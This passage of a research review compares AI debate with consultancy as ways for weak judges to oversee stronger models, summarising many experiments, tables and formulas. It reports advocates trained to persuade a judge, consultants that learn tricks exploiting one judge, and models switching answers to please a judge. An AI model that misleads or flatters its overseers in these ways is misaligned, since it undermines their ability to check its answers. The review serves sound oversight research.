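The downward trend in consultancy might come more from the model judge, which rarely disagreed with anyone, than from consultancy itself. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael objected that the judge had accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time.

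Such a high rate of agreement limits how accurate the judge can be. In assigned consultancy, each advocate defends the correct answer half the time, so its win rate is the average of the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Adding this to the formula for accuracy and rearranging gives

accuracy = 1.5 − win rate − false negative rate

A consultant that wins 90% of the time therefore limits the judge to 60% accuracy, even if the judge never rejects a correct answer. Once win rates are high, winning more often has to lower accuracy. Debates between copies of the same model have no such limit, because exactly one copy wins each debate, so the model's win rate is always 50%.

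The finding still has some value despite this objection. Developers do use model judges that tend to agree, and Khan and colleagues' human judges also made more mistakes in consultancy. But the finding didn't show what would happen with a judge that agreed less easily.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) built such a judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time even before they trained the consultant to persuade it. They then fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, so that its stated confidence matched how often it was right and it no longer favoured the consultant from the start.

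They also trained the advocates instead of choosing among drafts. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the debate format using transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. The model then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the team continued the debate from each one. Training made the model favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. They trained a separate consultant in a similar way, but without an opponent. Neither model was rewarded for making the judge more accurate.

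Training raised the debater's win rate from 31% to 67% against versions of itself from other stages of training. When the model debated a copy of itself, the judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version that had only learned from transcripts. This improvement is small, but a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a million.

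With a better-calibrated judge, the consultant's win rate rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. A 50% win rate doesn't cap accuracy, so accuracy could have risen or fallen. More persuasive consultants therefore neither helped this judge nor did measurable harm. Accuracy might still fall with a much more persuasive consultant, since this one won only half its cases.

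The improvement under debate also depends on the two sides being equally skilled. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported that judges became much less accurate when one debater was stronger than the other. The update also describes an early attempt to train debaters by reinforcement learning, in which stronger, evenly matched debaters did not improve judges' accuracy much.

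### What the opponent contributed

Unlike consultancy, debate gives the judge a case for each answer, lets the judge compare the cases side by side, and lets each advocate respond to the other. To separate these benefits, Arnesen and colleagues used two other forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the experimenters average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The accuracy figures are averages over all stages of training.

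| Protocol | What the judge hears | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, in separate sessions | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, with replies | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, and 7 of those came from hearing a case for both answers, without any replies. Averaging the results of two sessions, one for each answer, helps because a judge that is too easily convinced will overrate both answers, and the bias cancels out. Reading the cases together helps a little more because the judge can compare the evidence directly.

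Even the remaining 2 points may not come from refutation. The speeches in all three forms of consultancy came from the model trained without an opponent, while the debate speeches came from the model trained with one. Judges were also as accurate after one-round debates, where neither debater could reply to the other, as after two-round debates. Debaters accused each other of misreading the story, but Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that this affected the verdicts.

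Some of Khan and colleagues' results agree. Their model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and further rounds made the weaker judges worse. Compared with debates that included both quotations and arguments, the GPT-4-Turbo judge did much better when debaters could only quote the story and worse when they could only argue. The judge benefited from seeing the relevant passages, while the debaters' arguments mainly helped the side that was wrong.

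Elasky and colleagues also found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference in a test where the judge had all the material. But their critic saw the proposer's answer before giving its opening view, so the judge still received a direct response to that answer. Longer exchanges added little in these experiments, but that doesn't show that criticism itself is useless.

Training with an opponent also changed what the advocates learned. Arnesen and colleagues' trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the amount varied so much that the drop was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The team also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with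 GPT-4o (correlation 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Apparently the debater had learned to present evidence that other judges also found convincing, whereas the consultant had learned tricks that worked on one judge.

An opponent may therefore help even if the judge ignores its replies. An advocate that repeats itself or makes unsupported claims looks worse next to one that quotes the story, so training rewards such arguments less.

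### Perfect players and a simple judge

In August 2026, researchers returned to the image game and added the missing comparison with a lone agent. They divided each image into 36 cells, of which the judge saw four. The judge was again a small neural network trained on random cells. A program, rather than trained models, played against it. For each image, the program searched every possible game against this judge to find the best moves, so poor play could not explain the results.

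In consultancy, the agent named what the image showed and revealed the four cells that made the judge most confident in that claim. In debate, the agent and an opponent took turns revealing cells, and the opponent chose cells that lowered the judge's confidence. To vary the agents' strength, the researchers had them choose at random from their best few options. Agents with more options to choose from were weaker, and the weakest revealed cells entirely at random.

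The table shows how often the agent named the true class. The agent named whichever class it expected the judge to favour most, so these rates show whether the judge rewarded telling the truth. The images came from three collections, each used in its original form and in a harder version without the differences that simple classifiers rely on.

| Images | Random cells | Strongest lone agent | Strongest agents in debate |
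|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, harder | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, harder | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, harder | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the lone agent grew stronger, it named the true class less often in all six sets. Among the 58,905 possible combinations of four cells, a strong agent could find the rare ones that made the judge confident in a false class. In debate, the opponent's cells usually kept those combinations from working, and results stayed roughly the same as both agents grew stronger.

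However, debate did only slightly better than revealing cells at random. An agent that reveals random cells does best by naming the class that the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 combinations. Even at the strength where it performed best, debate beat this average by less than 3 percentage points. The opponent protected the judge from manipulation but added little to what the judge could already work out.

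The researchers then trained new judges to predict the true class from the games. These judges learned how agents choose cells when playing to win. When the judges could also see which class the agent had named, they mostly accepted it, but trusted it less when the cells looked wrong. On the original digits, the lone agent now named the true class 94.4% of the time, and the best of six versions of debate reached just over 94%. On the harder clothing images, the lone agent was right 75.5% of the time and the debates between 65% and 76%. Hiding which agent had revealed which cell made little difference, so these judges hardly used the fact that the two sides were opponents.

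These later games were too slow to solve completely, so the agents chose from samples of the possible moves. This may have made the lone agent less able to exploit the judge than in the first experiment. Still, the results suggest that the frozen judge's weaknesses caused much of consultancy's decline. A trained judge had fewer weaknesses, so there was less exploitation for an opponent to prevent.

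Arnesen and colleagues' results with stories fit this explanation. Correcting the judge's tendency to agree removed the downward trend in consultancy, and hearing both sides provided most of debate's advantage. Neither experiment gives much support to the mechanism in Irving and colleagues' theorem, in which a chain of replies narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it. The upward trend in debate is less consistent than the protection against manipulation. It appeared in both 2024 studies of stories, but Radhakrishnan saw no strong trend in 2023, and the trend in the image game was nearly flat.

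The image game leaves out much of what happens in a debate about text. Its agents couldn't explain anything. A few random cells often reveal what an image shows, but a few random lines from a novel rarely answer a question about it, so skilled advocates may have more to add when the material is text. Training a judge this way also requires many examples with known answers, which developers lack for the questions where they most need help. A human judge is in some ways closer to the frozen network, because nobody can retrain a person after every exchange.

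### Missing text and missing ability

The 2024 results come from GPT-4-Turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which are far weaker than the models developers train today. These models were reluctant or unable to defend false answers, which may have made debate look safer than it would be with a model better at defending them.

The judges were also at a disadvantage only because they lacked information, which an advocate could supply with a quotation that the tool had confirmed. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without the tool, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. Other subjects need other kinds of evidence, and some of what a strong model knows may have no source to quote.

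Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hiding a text from the judge is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability between judge and debaters. A judge that has every relevant fact can still lose track of a sophisticated false argument, and the dishonest debater can then win by being more convincing.

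## Does debate still help when the judge can see everything?

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate both with and without hidden material, using models that are now well out of date.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, everyone saw the same material. Five of these were text-only: exam questions on many subjects, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The sixth had college-level questions with images. Each task used 128 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides over three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

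Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, so the team also had each judge answer alone. On the tasks where an article was normally hidden from the judge, three of the four judges did better with a debate than alone, and all four did best when they were allowed to read the article.

On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate (p = 0.037) and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, less accurate. On the questions with images, debate made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

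Results are just as mixed with newer models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. The statistical evidence for both changes is weak (p = 0.044 and 0.068, respectively).

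The 2024 team also read 24 debates that its strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge itself made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use that objection. A more skilled debater could supply a missing quotation in the debates about hidden stories, but may not be able to help a judge that can't follow a correct objection.

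That may be why stronger debaters made less difference when nothing was hidden. On the article tasks, judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, as Khan and colleagues had found. On the text tasks without an article, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy varied little. The evidence that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate therefore comes mainly from tasks where the judge depends on the debaters for information.

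### Letting the advocate choose its answer

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues tested this by reusing their existing transcripts. They kept the consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen. For open debate, they followed the debater defending the model's own choice, while a second debater had to argue for the other answer.

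In open consultancy, judges agreed with the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Suppose a judge agrees with probability w in both cases, and the consultant is right with probability p. Then

accuracy = p × w + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

If p is above one half, accuracy rises with w, so this judge would do best by always agreeing, and even then it would only match the consultant's accuracy. With p = 0.84, the rate on the text tasks without an article, and a hypothetical w of 0.9, the judge would be right 77% of the time but would accept 90% of the wrong answers.

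Judges followed the model's choice less often in open debate than in open consultancy. They rejected its wrong choices much more often, but also its correct ones somewhat more often. Because most choices were correct, the extra rejections of correct answers could cancel out the benefit. On the article tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while the weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy. Debate still let fewer wrong answers through, which matters more than accuracy if the verdicts will serve as rewards.

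The first published figures made open consultancy look worse than it was. Roger pointed out that weak judges seemed to score lower than they would by trusting the consultant, which led Kenton and colleagues to find a bug. They had selected transcripts by the answer the judge would have chosen instead of the one the consultant would have chosen. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the strong model answering alone.

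### Is it fair to make an advocate defend a wrong answer?

Consultants assigned an answer defend wrong answers far more often than models that choose which answer to defend, so tests with assigned answers make consultancy look less accurate than it would be in practice.

Judges in the 2024 experiments accepted wrong answers more often when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them, so assigning answers doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger of each wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the model chooses wrongly mostly on hard questions, where the judge also struggles, while assigned wrong answers include many on easy questions.

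Sincerity may also affect how persuasive a model is. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then argued both for and against their own views, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. They were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed, in consultancy as well as in debate. A consultant defending an answer it thinks is wrong is therefore probably less likely to mislead a judge than one that is honestly mistaken. These questions have no correct answers, so the study can't show how much this would change a judge's error rate.

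Roger saw open consultancy as a way to get a model to reveal what it believes, not to catch its mistakes. This works only if a model trained to be convincing still argues for what it believes. It might instead learn to pick whichever answer is easier to defend, so Roger proposed training a consultant to find out.

A model that chooses its own answer may still be choosing what the judge wants to hear. Carro and colleagues found some early evidence of this, though they did not train the models. They told each model that the judge was a kind of person likely to disagree with it, and asked which side it wanted to argue. The models frequently switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely departed from their own views when they were given no description of the judge.

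*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), published as a preprint and a blog post, went further than open debate by also letting the critic agree with the proposer. Julian Michael objected in a comment that this was just a "scaffolded grader". He thinks scalable oversight needs tests in which the two sides really oppose each other, and that anything else is trying out different ways of arranging prompts.

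The team accepted that its debates weren't adversarial and said it wanted to train models in both adversarial and cooperative debate. Under its planned rewards for cooperative debate, the two models compete only when they disagree. If they agree, they get no reward when they are right, and both are penalized when they are wrong.

Both sides of this dispute are partly right, because the two tests measure different risks. An open test measures how well a judge handles a model's honest mistakes, which make up most errors in ordinary use. An assigned test is meant to measure how well a judge handles a model that tries to deceive, but it does so only if the model lies as well as a deceptive model would. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that current models don't lie that well.

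### Five pairings on code and logic puzzles

In the preprint, Elasky and colleagues compared their form of debate with open consultancy on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed the hidden tests, and a puzzle solution counted as correct if every cell matched. The judge saw the whole problem and answer.

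Within each pairing of debater and judge, every protocol started from the same proposed answers, so the proposer's luck can't explain differences between protocols. The table shows macro-F1, which penalises judges for favouring one verdict. "Answer only" is ordinary grading. In consultancy, the proposer also defended its answer in two speeches. In full debate, a critic gave its opinion of the answer, and both models then made two speeches.

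| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / gpt-oss 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
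| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the top three pairings and made no measurable difference in the bottom two. The intervals for the puzzles are wide, about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Claude, because there were only 120 puzzles. Debate also beat ordinary grading by 15 to 19 points in the top three pairings.

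Almost all of this benefit came from the first critique. In those pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. A developer who wants one label per answer can therefore stop after the first critique, which takes much less compute. The later speeches might still be useful in training, which this experiment didn't cover.

Elasky and colleagues report that moving from consultancy to debate lowered the false positive rate in the top three pairings by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the false negative rate stayed about the same. These figures appear to be shares of all verdicts, not of the verdicts on wrong answers. In their reply to Michael, Elasky and colleagues also gave the gains in balanced accuracy, which weights correct and wrong answers equally:

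balanced accuracy = 1 − (FPR + FNR) / 2

The gains were 13 to 14 points, so if the false negative rate stayed the same, the false positive rate must have fallen by twice as much, or 26 to 29 points. In the Qwen pairing, about 26% of the answers were wrong. A fall of 28.6 points among those equals 7.5 points across all answers, which fits the reported range. By the definition used for the other experiments, debate probably reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by more than 25 points.

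A critic corrects different mistakes in different judges. Compared with ordinary grading, one critique lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by 35 percentage points in the Qwen pairing and 20.5 points in the Gemini pairing. In the Claude pairing, the judge had been too strict. The critique raised the share of correct answers it accepted by 33 points, but also raised the share of wrong answers it accepted by 8.5 points.

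Michael also doubted that macro-F1 was the right measure. Because consultancy makes judges accept more answers, debate could score higher on macro-F1 even if neither protocol helped the judge tell right from wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge that guesses at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50 if it accepts half of them, but only about 0.40 if it accepts 90%. The team checked this for the larger Qwen pairing by calculating what random judges with the same acceptance rates would score. The difference between the protocols was about 1 point, compared with the measured 14. Accuracy also rose in the top three pairings, by 8 to 11 points.

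### When is a critic useful?

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The critic was clearly better than a judge that saw only the answer in the top three pairings, and about equally good in the bottom two.

Whether debate helped depended on the critic's lead over the judge. It is not enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the tasks classified 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly.

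To find out whether judges checked the claims, the team searched a sample of transcripts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. The rates below cover only cases where the judge's verdict was right.

| Debater / judge | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
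| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B / gpt-oss 20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 67% | 53% |

With a critic present, the gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking for itself. But the five pairings can't show whether the judge's checking and the critic's advantage over the judge both matter, because the pairings whose judges checked less were also the ones whose critics had no advantage. Elasky and colleagues call the comparison of critic and judge a hypothesis.

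Checking also may not have made the judges independent. In the larger Qwen pairing, whose judge almost always showed its own working, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap is expected, because critics make mistakes on harder problems. Still, the team concluded that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, even though they were instructed to treat both sides critically. In the top three pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was also within 3 points of the critic's.

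If so, the protocol works mainly by replacing a weak judge's opinion with a stronger model's. That still improves the labels, but a wrong answer that convinces the critic will usually be accepted by the judge too. The critics' mistakes were mostly accepting wrong answers rather than inventing faults in correct ones. In every pairing, the critic and the judge also came from the same developer, so they may have tended to miss the same errors.

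Two reruns of the larger Qwen pairing support this reading. When the 122-billion-parameter model was the judge, making the judge as capable as the critic, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3. Debate's macro-F1 hardly changed, while consultancy's rose from 0.69 to 0.81.

In the other rerun, the team kept the smaller judge but removed the instructions telling it to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. Those instructions were meant to make the judge more careful, but consultancy improved without them and debate's lead fell to 7 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They didn't rerun the puzzles with simpler instructions, so the gains there may also be overstated.

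Adding a second consultant was not an effective substitute for the critic. It made no clear difference in the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by about 6 points in the smaller one. A second consultant helped more in Arnesen and colleagues' story experiments, probably because it defended the opposite answer. Here, each consultant wrote and defended its own answer, so the judge heard more advocacy but no argument against either answer.

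### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added results for three pairings on competition mathematics, with more than 700 problems each. They count two of the three as successes for debate.

| Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
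| gpt-oss 120B / gpt-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Much of debate's lead over consultancy in the table exists because consultancy did worse than ordinary grading, by 7 to 11 points across all three pairings. After reading transcripts from the weaker pairings, the team thought the proposer's defence of its answer had talked judges into agreeing. Compared with ordinary grading, full debate helped only the larger Qwen pairing, by about 5 points. It made almost no difference to the gpt-oss judge and made the smallest judge worse.

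Macro-F1 also makes debate's gains in mathematics look large. In the larger Qwen pairing, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points on macro-F1 but by only 6.3 on balanced accuracy and 2.5 on accuracy. Someone who saw only the macro-F1 figure would expect far more of the judge's verdicts to change.

A developer who already has a model grade answers without any speeches needs to know whether debate does better. On code and puzzles, debate easily beats this method in the stronger pairings. On mathematics, the evidence for debate comes from only one pairing.

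### When checking a few claims makes things worse

A judge that is willing to check claims still has to pick the right ones to check. A 2026 experiment tested this by giving the judge limited access to a text. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated 106 questions about invented countries, three times each. The debaters could read a description of the countries. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims. The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

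| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Being able to check a few claims made the judges worse. With a single check, the larger judge's increase in mistakes was too big to be chance, but the smaller judge's could be. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, though on only 39 debates.

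The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them. For the larger judge, about 60% of these reversals happened because the checking model rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment and no dispute, but the checking model answered no. A better checking model might avoid such errors.

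About 80% of the smaller judge's reversals had a different cause. The judge checked a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, and took the confirmation as support for the whole argument. A judge that can see all the material could also make this mistake, since a misleading argument can consist entirely of true statements. The larger judge made it less often, so better judges may be less prone to it.

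### Letting the experts reach agreement

In most of these debates, the two sides could write whatever they liked within a word limit. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) studied this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a cooperative procedure called disagreement resolution.

Two expert models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, identifies the point their disagreement depends on, and decides whether to keep its answer or switch. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

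For a weak judge, the appeal is that there may be no dispute left to settle. If q is the probability that the judge sides with the correct expert when the two still disagree, then roughly

accuracy = P(experts agree on the correct answer) + P(experts still disagree) × q

In a debate with fixed positions, the experts always disagree at the end, so accuracy is q. If the judge can't follow the arguments at all, q is one half. With such a judge, disagreement resolution is more accurate than debate as long as the experts persuade each other of the right answer more often than the wrong one.

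Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where two experts disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o mini and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The table shows average accuracy, with the more accurate expert's score for comparison.

| Experts | Judge alone | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement resolution | Better expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
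| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

The debate judges did no better than picking one of the two experts at random. Letting the experts respond to each other made these weak judges 8 points less accurate than when the experts argued separately. This test is harder than most because it leaves out every question on which the experts agreed.

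Disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 points on average, but most of that gap came from one pair of experts. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution did worse than double consultancy. On average, it also did slightly worse than always believing the better expert, although a developer without known answers might not know which expert is better.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, contributed very little, because the experts nearly always agreed and it accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than a third of the questions still ended with a wrong answer, almost always because both experts had settled on it. The procedure therefore protects against persuasive wrong answers only when the experts are honest and usually right, and Jiang and colleagues state that they assume reliable experts. The procedure was also less useful with better judges. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet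 4 as the experts, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger ones.

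## Does debate protect human judges better than consultancy does?

Irving and colleagues designed debate for human judges, but the first experiments with people found no benefit. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported tests of very short debates in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes both as short debates without full access to the information.

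### Longer debates with skilled debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) got a better result with longer debates. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations from it. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to end the debate.

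The judges gave a probability for each answer, and the team scored them with

score = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The score penalises confident mistakes and, more mildly, long sessions. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there would score −1.

In consultancy, one person argued for an answer picked at random. The team also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human advocates. People judged every session. The table's last column gives the share of wrong answers the judges accepted (for debate, 100% minus accuracy).

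| Advocates | Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 40% |
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 22% |

With human advocates, judges were 10 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). The gap was larger for wrong answers accepted, as dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time and dishonest debaters won 16% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies. Only the judges of human debates scored better on average than a judge would by giving 50% confidence and ending the session immediately.

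With GPT-4 as the consultant, the usual pattern reversed, and judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4 in clumsy lies, or got it to make a good case for the other answer, and correctly concluded that it was defending the wrong answer. When it was honest, judges had no lie to catch and stayed unsure. So consultancy looked safe with GPT-4 because the model was bad at deceiving people, which may not be true of later models.

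The team concluded that more skilled advocates make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. With people instead of GPT-4 as advocates, judges' accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%), but neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result. The team also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the project, after judges had gained practice and the mix of debaters had changed. Khan and colleagues later found a similar 10-point lead for debate with human judges and GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate.

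Judges could have avoided some of their mistakes in debate. In a third of the about 24 debates they got wrong, they stopped either after a single round or as soon as they changed their minds, which gave the other side no chance to answer. The team suggests making judges wait at least one more round in both cases.

### When judges already have an opinion

The judges of these stories had almost no opinion beforehand. In 91% of debates, their initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55%. People who grade real answers often start with a view on the subject or on how far to trust the model, so confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, could decide their verdict.

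In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied judges who knew that a model was usually right. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but these gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

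In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering. Those who only chatted were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also read a one-turn debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by believing the model. Like the 2022 experiments, this one doesn't support using very short debates, but it doesn't test longer ones in which the two sides reply to each other.

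In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected judges from 650 candidates by their views on COVID-19. They chose 34 people who shared the scientific mainstream's views and 34 who were sceptical of them. The judges assessed statements from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones.

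Each judge gave a verdict before and after a three-round session with GPT-4o. Two copies argued opposite sides in debate, and one copy argued for an assigned verdict in consultancy. The judge could question the advocates, who could cite reference sources. The team collected 448 sessions of each kind. It also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy in debate, before → after | Accuracy in consultancy, before → after | Debate's lead afterwards |
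|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The overall lead and the lead among mainstream judges were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The lead among sceptical judges was not significant according to the paper's text (p = 0.2), although a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The text is more likely to be right, because a lead of 4.7 points over about 440 sessions could easily be due to chance.

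Rahman and colleagues found that debate's advantage over consultancy did not differ significantly between judges with mainstream views and sceptical judges (p = 0.13). Accuracy after debate was nearly the same in both groups. The groups differed mainly in how they responded to a lone consultant, who made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges slightly more accurate.

Based on the paper's figures, when the consultant argued for the wrong side, mainstream judges agreed with it in 71% of sessions and sceptical judges in 53%. When the consultant was right, the two groups agreed with it about equally often (86% and 82%). Sceptical judges may have been warier of an AI adviser, though the experiment wasn't designed to show this. In debate, the wrong side won about 30% of the time with both groups.

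Judges' confidence was also more reliable after debate than after consultancy. The team measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge stated and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate. After consultancy it was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 judges would have scored by always saying 50%.

The study was a weaker test of prior beliefs than its design suggests. Before the sessions, sceptical judges were only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges, so their general views on COVID-19 apparently had little effect on how they judged these specific claims.

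### Changing minds in the right direction

The October 2026 experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* used a stronger advocate, Claude Opus 4.5, and started with beliefs that were more clearly wrong. The 507 participants had no special knowledge of the ten science and technology topics, including nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each person took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from an earlier debate how the advocates behaved.

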